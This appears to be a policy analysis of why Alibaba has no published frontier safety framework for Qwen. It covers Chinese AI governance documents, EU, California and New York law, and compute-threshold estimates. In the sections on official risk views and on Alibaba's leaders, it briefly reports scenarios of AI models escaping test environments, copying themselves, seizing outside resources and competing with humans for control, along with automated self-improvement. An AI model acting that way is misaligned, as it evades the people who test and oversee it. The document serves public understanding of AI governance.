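The committee has been more specific about some technical measures. According to Sheehan and Singer, version 2.0 suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It also recommended that developers exclude sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training. Alibaba's data filter for Qwen4-Max applies the same idea to cyberattacks, so the state framework may well have shaped how Alibaba builds its models, though the company is not known to have made that connection.

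### State grades and company thresholds

A company's capability threshold concerns what a model can do, regardless of who uses it or why. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), for instance, is based on capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk without additional mitigations.

| | Grade under the state framework | Company capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What it rates | A use of AI, by scenario, intelligence and scale | A model, by what it can do |
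| Who measures | The company, with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators | The company, sometimes with outside testers |
| What follows | Countermeasures that match the grade, with details for each industry | Safeguards that the company has named in advance and, in stricter frameworks, a halt |
| What binds | Nothing directly, though regulators can use the grades as a yardstick | The company's own promise, which it can revise |

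Companies do some of the measuring themselves, which weakens the regulatory explanation. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the bodies that drafted version 3.0, described the system as combining companies' self-assessments, third-party verification, and regulators' reviews and spot checks. In the same report, 央广网 says companies bear the main responsibility. A company that assesses itself needs some idea of which results are unacceptable, so Alibaba presumably has one, which it could publish.

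The state's testing system is also unfinished. Wang Zhiwei, who works at the CAC's data and technology centre, told the state broadcaster, as 央广网 reported, that China urgently needs more regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Alibaba therefore cannot point to a mature state testing system that makes its own tests unnecessary.

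Version 3.0 probably has more force than "non-binding" suggests. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a broadcast interview republished by the Hangzhou news site 杭州网 (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026) that regulators can measure companies against it, and that companies which follow it can win more trust from users. A business that needs the CAC's approval for its launches has a strong reason to follow it.

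In its principles, TC260 calls for active research into consensus norms for responding to catastrophic AI risks, which suggests that China does not have such norms yet. No published Chinese rule is known to specify how much help with a pathogen or a cyberattack would make a model too dangerous to release. The committee's separate emergency guide defines four levels of severity, as Zhang and colleagues note, but they apply to security incidents that have already happened. So the claim that the state defines unacceptable risk is largely true of content, but for dangerous capabilities the state has named the risks without publicly setting thresholds.

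### Alibaba's part in writing the rules

Alibaba helps write some of these documents, and its safety work may go into them instead of a policy of its own. The acknowledgements in version 2.0 list Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors, according to Sheehan and Singer. OhmyNews reports that 26 research institutes, universities and companies contributed to version 3.0. The notice on Xinhuanet names two state bodies but mentions companies only as a group.

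Alibaba has taken part in policy work in other ways. In December 2024 it released a report with the China Electronics Standardization Institute on the development and governance of large models, the third year Alibaba had published such research, according to Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba has proposed a governance path for AI* (2024). Alibaba and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance jointly wrote *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, a consultation draft on global AI governance. Someone from Alibaba also co-wrote an article in *Science* that described China's AI rules and called for a consolidated AI law, according to Zhang and colleagues.

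Working through standards has an advantage for safety because a mandatory standard, unlike a policy of Alibaba's own, would also bind Qwen's competitors. Such a standard may not take long to arrive. Sheehan and Singer compare the state framework to the voluntary risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulation much faster.

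Still, a name in the acknowledgements doesn't show what Alibaba proposed, or whether it argued for stricter or looser rules. A general standard also doesn't show whether Alibaba tested Qwen4-Max's ability to help with biological weapons, or what it would have done about a bad result.

A more revealing document is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which appeared in November 2026, the month Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max. It was written mainly by researchers at Chinese institutions, and Alibaba Cloud staff were among the contributors. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, the report recommends setting capability thresholds in advance, testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, and having a way to shut the system down. It also cites the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta as useful reference points.

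These recommendations cover most of what Alibaba has not published. The World Internet Conference says the report does not represent the position of any individual or institution, and some contributors only commented on it, so it does not commit Alibaba to anything. But people at Alibaba evidently know about capability thresholds and were willing to be named in a report that recommends them.

### The rules of 2026

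In 2026 the Chinese government moved closer to regulating what AI systems can do, beginning with agents. On 8 May the CAC and other departments issued a policy that sets safety baselines for agents and calls for graded governance. The policy identifies "operational loss of control" as a risk and calls on developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour, The Standard reported. It also calls for users to keep the final say over decisions. The newspaper describes these points as requirements, but Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a note by lawyers who advise companies on AI, classes the text as a policy document, so it is probably closer to official guidance than to law.

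China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, the head of the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. The standard could matter more than all the guidance because companies would have to follow it. But if it resembles the agent appendix in version 3.0, it will regulate identities, permissions and approvals, and a developer could comply without measuring whether its model helps people build weapons.

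The Commerce Ministry has come closest to setting a capability threshold. In October it proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets, according to The Business Times' *China’s top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models*. The draft could also restrict the deployment abroad of large language models that count as "world-leading". The proposal resembles an if-then commitment because a tool's ability to do this kind of damage would trigger the export ban, but the state makes the rule rather than the developer.

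The export ban has gaps as a safety rule. It does not stop a company from training a dangerous model or offering it to customers in China, and, as reported, it does not mention biological or chemical weapons. The ministry may not have intended it mainly as a safety rule. Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, said in the Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times that Beijing increasingly regards cyber capabilities as strategic assets that call for tighter export controls.

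The draft may nevertheless have influenced Alibaba already, since it gives the company a commercial reason to keep Qwen's offensive abilities low. The Business Times presents the weaker offensive abilities of new models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot as following the proposal. The timing leaves some doubt, because Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November, only weeks after the ministry published its plans, and much of the work on a model's training data comes long before a launch. Alibaba could have filtered data for the last stages of training in that time, known about the plans earlier, or had other reasons to limit these abilities. If the draft was the cause, a mere proposal from the state visibly affected how Alibaba built its model, which would arguably be the best evidence for the regulatory explanation.

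In early November, China's top economic planning body said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers, and one of its officials said the country intends to build security measures into the development process. Alibaba might reasonably expect any framework it wrote now to need rewriting within a year or two, but Western developers have the same problem and publish new versions.

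### Passivity, and whether anything forbids a framework

Even someone who accepts this account of Chinese regulation could call Alibaba passive. Alibaba knows Qwen better than any regulator does and will usually be the first to see a new dangerous ability. While the company waits for the state to set a limit, the public has none to hold it to. The Future of Life Institute evidently did not consider the regulatory environment a sufficient excuse, because it told Alibaba to publish a full framework.

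Alibaba's defenders can reply that obeying a law is worth more than making a promise. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic cited collective action problems, meaning roughly that one company's restraint achieves little if the others carry on. Alibaba cannot drop the security assessment, and its competitors in China have to pass it too, so a company doesn't fall behind by complying.

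This reply is right about enforcement, which is a reason to be cautious about treating a published framework as proof of safety. But the security assessment gives firm protection only against the risks it covers, such as a chatbot spreading forbidden content. It gives little protection against a chatbot that helps someone attack a hospital's computers. A company could pass the state assessment and also publish a framework with thresholds for the risks that the assessment leaves out.

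Zhang and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves, and four of the six work at Chinese universities. They treat Anthropic's retreat as a reason to write frameworks into Chinese law, and recommend that regulators require evaluations of catastrophic risk and make frontier developers maintain frameworks. China divides its emergency response into four phases, and they argue that a framework fits the first two, prevention and monitoring. A framework could fit there only if company thresholds were compatible with state authority.

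Chinese rules do not require a company framework, but none is known to forbid one, and several official and professional documents encourage something similar. TC260 criticises closed models because the developer alone designs their safety mechanisms, under opaque rules that outsiders find hard to audit. Qwen4-Max is a closed model, and publishing a framework would be an obvious way to answer this criticism. The 2025 revision of the industry pledge added the prevention of frontier AI risks, and CAICT planned to put it into practice with the signatories through disclosure and testing, as IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) reported. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published its own thresholds.

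Lawyers also seem comfortable with companies setting their own risk limits. *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（下）*, the second part of the Mondaq note on the May policy, advises companies that use agents to have senior management define how much risk is acceptable and which uses to prohibit. It suggests sorting agents into four levels by the harm they could do, with stricter testing for the upper two, and says a high-risk agent with uncorrected problems should in principle not go into service. That last rule is a small if-then commitment, and it comes from lawyers whose job is to keep clients out of trouble with regulators. The same principle applies to a developer's limits on its own models, although those would be more sensitive than limits set by companies that use agents.

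The government could still discourage a framework informally. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reported that a Foreign Ministry spokesman said of AI governance in September 2026 that "No single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own". He was answering a question about warnings from the American AI industry and making the case for the United Nations, so his remark was probably not an instruction to Alibaba.

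A more plausible deterrent is that if Alibaba published a threshold, it might later have to announce that a model had crossed it, and the regulator that controls its launches would quickly find out. No evidence shows that Alibaba has considered this risk. It could also have avoided the risk by giving its thresholds to the regulator privately, in which case Qwen's users would not know them.

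## Whether European or American law requires a framework from Alibaba

Chinese rules do not require Alibaba to write a framework, but it offers Qwen to developers worldwide, and some foreign laws now require such documents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from 1 January 2027. These laws help explain why Western companies continue to publish frameworks, but not why they started, since Anthropic and OpenAI wrote theirs before any of the laws existed.

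A company can keep its framework private or show it only to a regulator. European law mainly covers what a developer does and what it can show the regulator, while the two American laws require publication. Qwen4-Max probably falls under the strictest European rules and probably falls outside the American ones, so foreign law may not require Alibaba to publish a framework.

### What the EU AI Act requires

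The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm or strongly affect the EU market. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training compute exceeds 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP).

The Commission can also add a model to the class even if it falls below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria include how many businesses in the EU use the model, but not the developer's revenue. A popular Qwen model could therefore qualify without passing the threshold.

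Alibaba could contest the presumption. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a provider must show from the model's capabilities that it presents no systemic risk. Alibaba has said it found no evidence of significant high-risk capabilities in Qwen4-Max, but the Commission would presumably want to see the tests behind that claim.

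artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a copy of the legal text, gives four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, which includes attacking it to find weaknesses. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

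The article does not mention a framework or a capability threshold. In principle, a provider could comply by producing test reports and security plans. But it is hard to show that you have adequately reduced a risk without deciding how much risk is too much, so a company that took these duties seriously would end up writing most of a framework.

Alibaba's location in Hangzhou does not exempt it from the Act. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act covers models that a provider places on the EU market, but not those still in research and development. The definition of a provider in Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* applies "whether for payment or free of charge", so free downloads can count too. A Qwen model that Alibaba offered only in China would normally fall outside the Act, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the rules can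 apply to a model that a company uses only internally if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts developers of open-weight models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model, provided that the licence is free and open-source and that the weights, architecture and usage information are public. The developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

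Qwen4-Max is closed, so it cannot use the exemption. The smaller Qwen4 models that Alibaba has promised to release could use it if they stay below the compute threshold and the Commission does not designate them. Alibaba would then have the lightest duties for the models it could not withdraw after release. European companies that adapt these models would rarely take over Alibaba's responsibilities, because a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only in exceptional cases.

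Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Alibaba's turnover is well over $100 billion a year, so it could be fined more than $3 billion. Models already on the market before August 2025, including the original Qwen3 series, have until August 2027 to comply.

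### Whether Qwen passes the compute threshold

Outsiders can estimate training compute with a simple formula:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make a prediction, and about four to calculate how the parameters should change. Recent large Qwen models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count towards an estimate of training compute. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters but activates 71 billion of them, according to Singh, so using the total would make the estimate about 34 times too high.

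The Qwen3 technical report, as quoted by Stanford CRFM, says that Alibaba trained the series on 36 trillion tokens. Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest open-weight model of the series, has 22 billion active parameters. Training it therefore took about 6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion FLOP, or 4.8 × 10^24, just under half the EU threshold.

Singh gives no token count for Qwen4-Max, so readers would have to find it in Alibaba's technical documentation to calculate the model's compute. Without it, the formula can still show how many tokens the model would need to cross each legal threshold. It can do the same for Qwen3.8-Max, which must have had about 95 billion active parameters, since Alibaba says its successor activates 25% fewer.

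| Model | Active parameters | Compute if trained on 36 trillion tokens | Tokens needed to pass 10^25 (EU) | Tokens needed to pass 10^26 (California, New York) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 billion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 76 trillion | 758 trillion |
| Qwen3.8-Max | about 95 billion | 2.0 × 10^25 | 17.6 trillion | 176 trillion |
| Qwen4-Max | 71 billion | 1.5 × 10^25 | 23.5 trillion | 235 trillion |

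Only the Qwen3 row uses a known number of training tokens. Qwen4-Max would pass the EU threshold if Alibaba trained it on at least about two-thirds as much text as Qwen3. Alibaba probably did, because developers have tended to use more text with each generation, and Alibaba doubled the amount between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

The formula also leaves out some computation. Reinforcement learning can add considerably to the total, because the model has to generate many answers to learn from. Alibaba also used older Qwen models to write trillions of tokens of training text for Qwen3, and the estimate excludes that computation. The true figures are therefore higher, which makes it more likely that Qwen4-Max is above 10^25. The result for Qwen3-235B-A22B is unlikely to change, because that would require the missing stages to have used more compute than its main training.

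If Qwen4-Max passed the threshold and Alibaba offers it in the EU, Alibaba has to notify the Commission. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act* gives the deadline as two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. If a provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative.

News coverage does not mention any notification from Alibaba, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because providers send notifications through EU SEND, which the European Commission uses to keep the documents confidential. The list of models with systemic risk, which the Commission must publish and keep up to date, is a better source.

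The system also depends a good deal on companies reporting their own compute honestly. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups warned that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. Uuk (2026) summarised the letter in November in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### The Code of Practice, which Alibaba has not signed

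The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code, written by independent experts, that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk, and commits them to adopting a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework".

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such a document might look like. It is written for an imaginary developer and based mainly on this chapter. It always covers four risks: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer defines at least one tier beyond what its models can do now and estimates when they might reach it. The developer does a full assessment before it puts a model on the market, and also runs quick tests during training, for example each time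 effective compute doubles.

Alibaba's description of its safeguards for Qwen4-Max partly covers two of the four risks in the European code, cyber and CBRN. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for all four, which suggests that OpenAI wrote it with the code in mind.

As of 9 September 2026, the Commission listed twenty-one companies as signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Neither Alibaba nor any other large Chinese developer was on the list. Companies can sign at any time, and the Commission warns that new signatures can take time to appear, so Alibaba could have signed since.

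A company that declines to sign the code must still comply with the Act, but it loses a convenient way of showing that it does. For signatories, the European Commission mainly checks whether they keep to the code. Alibaba would instead have to persuade the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means" of complying, and a framework would be an obvious thing to present.

Even if Alibaba signed the code, the public might not be able to read its framework. In METR's example, the developer sends model reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, but publishes only summaries of its framework and reports, and only "as necessary". Mistral has signed the code but had not published a framework as of June 2026. The lack of a published framework therefore does not prove that a company has broken European law or that it has no internal framework.

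### The Commission's questions to Chinese companies

In August 2026, within a month of gaining new powers, the AI Office used them to send requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August, whereas Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date must be closer, because Borak's report appeared on 26 August.

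Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that the recipients of the requests included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report from the German news agency dpa, says there were several Chinese recipients. Neither report names the Chinese companies. Alibaba is a plausible recipient because developers use Qwen widely, but no public source confirms that it received a request. The Commission evidently believes that the Act can apply to companies in China.

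It would also matter which questions Alibaba received. Virkkunen said the Commission sent safety questions to around ten companies with the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data to around twenty. Mondaq describes the safety questions as covering security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission also sent guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. Alibaba would find the safety questions uncomfortable, because its flagship model has had no known outside review. Its answers to the copyright questions would reveal little about whether it had a framework.

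The AI Office called its letters "simple" requests, but dpa describes them as binding, and the European Commission's *Article 91*, which governs general-purpose models, says that the provider "shall supply the information requested". Mondaq explains that a company may decline to answer a simple request about some other AI products. The Commission can ask for the documents a provider has drawn up under the Act and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It can also fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

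Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers before the regulator, takes the questions as a sign that the AI Office expects companies to have finished preparing. He says they should by now have checked whether their models carry systemic risk, written the necessary documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the code or met the substance of its three chapters another way. If Alibaba's models carry systemic risk, the company should therefore have something like a framework ready to show.

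The Commission must keep the information it receives confidential, including trade secrets, so Qwen's users would not see Alibaba's answers. The known follow-up so far has concerned other companies. Uuk reported that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents. No regulator in Europe or the United States is known to have acted against Alibaba for lacking a framework.

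### California and New York

The American laws come closest to requiring the kind of framework Alibaba lacks. SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If such a developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it must write a framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The company chooses its own thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the framework must explain how it sets them, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights.

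New York's RAISE Act, as lawmakers amended it in 2026, has the same compute and revenue thresholds and also requires a published framework.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue trigger | None | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
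| Territorial reach | Models on the EU market, wherever the developer is based | No exemption for foreign developers, but no express rule on reach abroad | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Open-weight models | Some exemptions, which models with systemic risk lose | No exemption | No exemption |
| Must the developer have a framework? | Not by name, though the code asks signatories for one | Yes | Yes |
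| Must it publish the framework? | No, though the code calls for summaries where necessary | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Alibaba's revenue is many times the threshold, but Qwen4-Max almost certainly falls short on compute. It would need about 235 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26, more than six times as many as Qwen3 had. If Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens, the stages that the formula omits would have to use more than five times as much compute as the main training. This is possible, but nothing known about the model suggests it.

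Above 10^25, a developer that sells in Europe has to manage severe risks and answer to a regulator. Neither American state requires it to tell the public how it manages them unless the model is above 10^26, and the penalty for not complying is trivial for a company of Alibaba's size. A model between the two thresholds, as Qwen4-Max probably is, can therefore be subject to serious safety duties that outsiders have no way of checking.

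Alibaba could leave this range within a few model generations. A model with 300 billion active parameters and 60 trillion training tokens would use about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the company is planning far more data-centre capacity. If Alibaba trained such a model and offered it in California or New York, it would have to publish a framework or dispute that the state's law applied to it. It could no longer argue that its models were too small, but California might struggle to enforce its law against a developer in Hangzhou, because it is unclear from the text how far the law reaches.

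## The explanation from views of AI risk in China and at Alibaba

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their frameworks before any law required them, presumably because people at both companies believed that AI could soon become catastrophically dangerous. If Alibaba's leaders do not believe this, or do not want to say it, they have little reason to write one.

A developer that writes a framework accepts that its next model might help cause a catastrophe, and that it might discover this before it knows how to make the model safe. Otherwise it would not need a rule about when to stop. A developer that sees AI as a tool will worry more about who uses it and for what, so it will write rules for users and moderate their requests, which is much of what Alibaba is known to have done before Qwen4-Max.

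Afra, a writer on Chinese technology, made the cultural argument in a guest column for the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2025. Afra sees a "faith gap" in China: technologists constantly talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general cognitive abilities of a human, but don't believe in it. Silicon Valley often treats technology as a force with its own direction, while Chinese tech culture treats it as a tool. China also has no public figure like Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who was among the first to argue that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. The column relies heavily on Afra's own impressions, including those from five weeks of visiting start-ups and innovation parks, and Afra thought the culture was already changing.

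### How Chinese officials describe the danger

Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as powerful but governable, and expect technical standards, regulation and state oversight to contain the risks, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a report by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. This is a journalist's summary, not official doctrine, but it fits the state's published guidance.

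In the same report, Brian Tse of Concordia AI said that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ on how these are "framed and prioritised". If he is right, different priorities might explain the missing framework, but ignorance of the risks does not. The state's check before a launch is mostly about content, so a safety team with limited time will work on content first. But in that case the team's priorities come from the law at least as much as from its beliefs about risk.

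Officials who call AI governable can still take extreme scenarios seriously. In the first version of the state's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, TC260 did not rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. According to CNA, an expert commentary on the regulator's website then explained that a new principle on preventing loss of control was aimed at risks to human survival. Version 3.0 also names loss of control.

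In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically. Specialists interpreted the speech differently in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of short commentaries. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies doubted that the speech showed concern about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. She pointed out that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before the speech, the Communist Party's main theory journal published an essay that seemed to favour a broad meaning that included preserving human judgement and power.

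Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a subtle but meaningful shift in Chinese decision-makers' interest in model safety. She wrote that they had regarded the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and had thought it sufficient to regulate applications. They became more interested as the models approached the frontier. Lu was unsure whether action would follow, and noted that China still imposes only modest requirements on the models themselves. Her explanation for the shift had little to do with culture, and a deep cultural difference should not begin to fade as soon as a country's models improve.

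### The reaction to American calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI called for AI companies to moderate the pace of frontier development. China Daily, a state newspaper, described their call as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared the plan to a club that drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Global Times, another state newspaper, accused Anthropic of using a "Cold War playbook" to hold back Chinese AI, and Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering", as CNA reported.

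Such a reaction could make publishing a framework awkward for Alibaba. Anthropic published the first one, so a Chinese company that followed might appear to accept rules from a rival that state media accuse of trying to hold China back. No evidence shows that Alibaba has reasoned this way. The editorials appeared three years after Anthropic's first policy, so they cannot explain why Alibaba had no framework in 2024 or 2025, although older suspicions of the same kind might.

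The newspapers objected to American companies coordinating a slowdown, whereas a framework commits one company to test its own models, and Alibaba could write one without the agreement of any American company. In the passages quoted, neither newspaper denied the danger of AI. China Daily complained that a global safety framework without China would not be global, and Global Times argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

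Other officials were openly worried that month. Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration of China called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. A Chinese model with the same abilities could do the same damage, so his concern is also a reason to test Qwen.

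### What Alibaba's leaders say

Several of Alibaba's best-known figures talk about AI much as Afra would expect. Chairman Joe Tsai told the China Development Forum in March 2026 that the ultimate goal of AI is not only to develop the most advanced model but also to spread useful applications through society, according to Hong Kong news service etnet's *阿里巴巴蔡崇信：AI普及將帶來巨大市場機會* (2026). Alibaba founder Jack Ma told schoolteachers that society is mostly unprepared for AI, and he worried about disappearing occupations and outdated schooling, according to Znews' Vietnamese report of the conversation, *Tỷ phú Jack Ma dự đoán tương lai giáo dục trong thời đại AI*.

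Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, now directs Zhejiang Lab, a research institute. On 10 September 2026, days before the state-media editorials, he gave a talk about AI that focused on carbon emissions and the use of natural resources. He wants AI to help cities meet the United Nations' development goals with a tenth of the resources. 凤凰网 published the talk as *阿里云创始人王坚：AI圈集体跑偏了* (2026), a headline claiming that the whole AI world had gone off course. Jobs and emissions are serious concerns, but a company that worried only about these would not write a frontier safety framework.

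Eddie Wu, the chief executive, is an exception to this pattern. In his 2024 speech at Alibaba's annual Apsara Conference, he said the world was in the early stages of a transformation towards AGI, according to the company's own text (Alibaba Cloud, 2024). A year later he told the same conference that AGI now appeared inevitable and was only a beginning, to be followed by artificial superintelligence (ASI), which surpasses human intelligence and improves itself. In that speech, which Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) gives in full, Wu described three stages in which AI first learns from people, then acts in the world to assist them, and finally surpasses them by learning from raw data and upgrading its own design.

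Wu expected superintelligence to help with medicine, clean energy and even interstellar travel. He also asked how people would coexist with an intelligence beyond their own, the question behind much of the worry about loss of control. "We are optimistic about the future," he answered, and described homes and factories full of agents working around the clock. The transcript mentions privacy as a weakness of how models are delivered today, but it mentions no severe risk. Wu again outlined three stages leading to superintelligence at the World Internet Conference that November, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the business site TMTPost.

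By September 2026 Alibaba was reporting progress on the third stage. Wu said the Qwen team had made "meaningful progress" on recursive self-improvement, in which a model identifies its own limitations and designs experiments to overcome them, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils sweeping strategy encompassing AI models, chips and data centres*. Alibaba's press release (2026) described more than a month of fully automated runs in which Qwen3.8-Max completed 33 cycles of designing training procedures, validating data, running experiments and diagnosing errors. The updated model scored five points higher on Artificial Analysis' index.

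李 (2026), in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, attributes the gain to self-improvement, post-training and other techniques, so the automated cycles may account for only part of it. *阿里的蒸汽机时代* (2026), a commentary on TMTPost's Chinese site, points out that the results come from Alibaba and need more outside verification.

Even if Alibaba exaggerated, it chose to announce the automation of AI research as an achievement. Many Western frameworks treat such automation as a risk, because a model that improves itself could gain dangerous abilities faster than people can test for them. Alibaba is not known to have said how much automation would be too much. The Chinese state's guidance was more cautious than Alibaba's publicity, as TC260 had included its warning about self-improving AI in version 3.0 only eight days before Alibaba's announcement.

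The published accounts quote only parts of Wu's 2026 speech, so he may have discussed dangers that journalists left out. 李 does report him saying that AI has to align with human culture, aesthetics and values. But he was introducing models that understand voices, images and expressions, so he probably meant that they should suit people's tastes and customs, not that people should be able to keep control of them. Lianhe Zaobao's *阿里CEO：未来机器会承担99.9%的思考工作* (2026) reports his prediction that machines will do 99.9% of the world's thinking and leave people more time for creativity.

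Qwen's researchers have appeared at similar events. Lin Junyang, then Qwen's technical lead, joined a summit in Beijing in January 2026. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) lists the summit's main topics as the technology gap with the United States, AI for business, and how to get Chinese researchers to take more risks on unproven ideas. Liu Dayiheng, who heads Qwen's language-model work, presented the self-improvement results in September, according to JawaPos' *Alibaba Bangun Ekosistem AI dari Cip hingga Pusat Data untuk Kejar Superinteligensi* (2026). Speakers at these events have reason to talk about capability, so the appearances reveal little about what either man thinks of the dangers.

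Alibaba made its fullest known public statement on severe risk when it launched Qwen4-Max in November. The Business Times noted that Chinese developers had disclosed more about safety in recent months, as concern about "rogue AI" grew around the world.

### Chinese experts who share the concern

Some influential people in China have worried about catastrophic risk for years. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the concern to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. The concern gained standing in 2023, when leading Chinese researchers took part in the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and prominent Chinese figures signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

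In February 2025 members of this circle launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing Chinese institutions that they describe as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award; Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. They have credibly claimed government support, though the association's exact relationship with the government is unclear.

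The association's existence weakens any claim that Chinese elites dismiss these dangers, but it puts little pressure on Alibaba. As of June 2025, the association's main job was to represent China abroad, and it did not appear to have the structure to test frontier models independently. Singer and colleagues think the government backs it mainly to gain a place in international discussions, while economic growth remains the more immediate priority.

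Academics are also interested in the superintelligence that Wu is pursuing. In July 2026 a team led by Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, released a report on risk and ethics in an age of superintelligence, as announced in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *"Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI" Officially Released* (2026).

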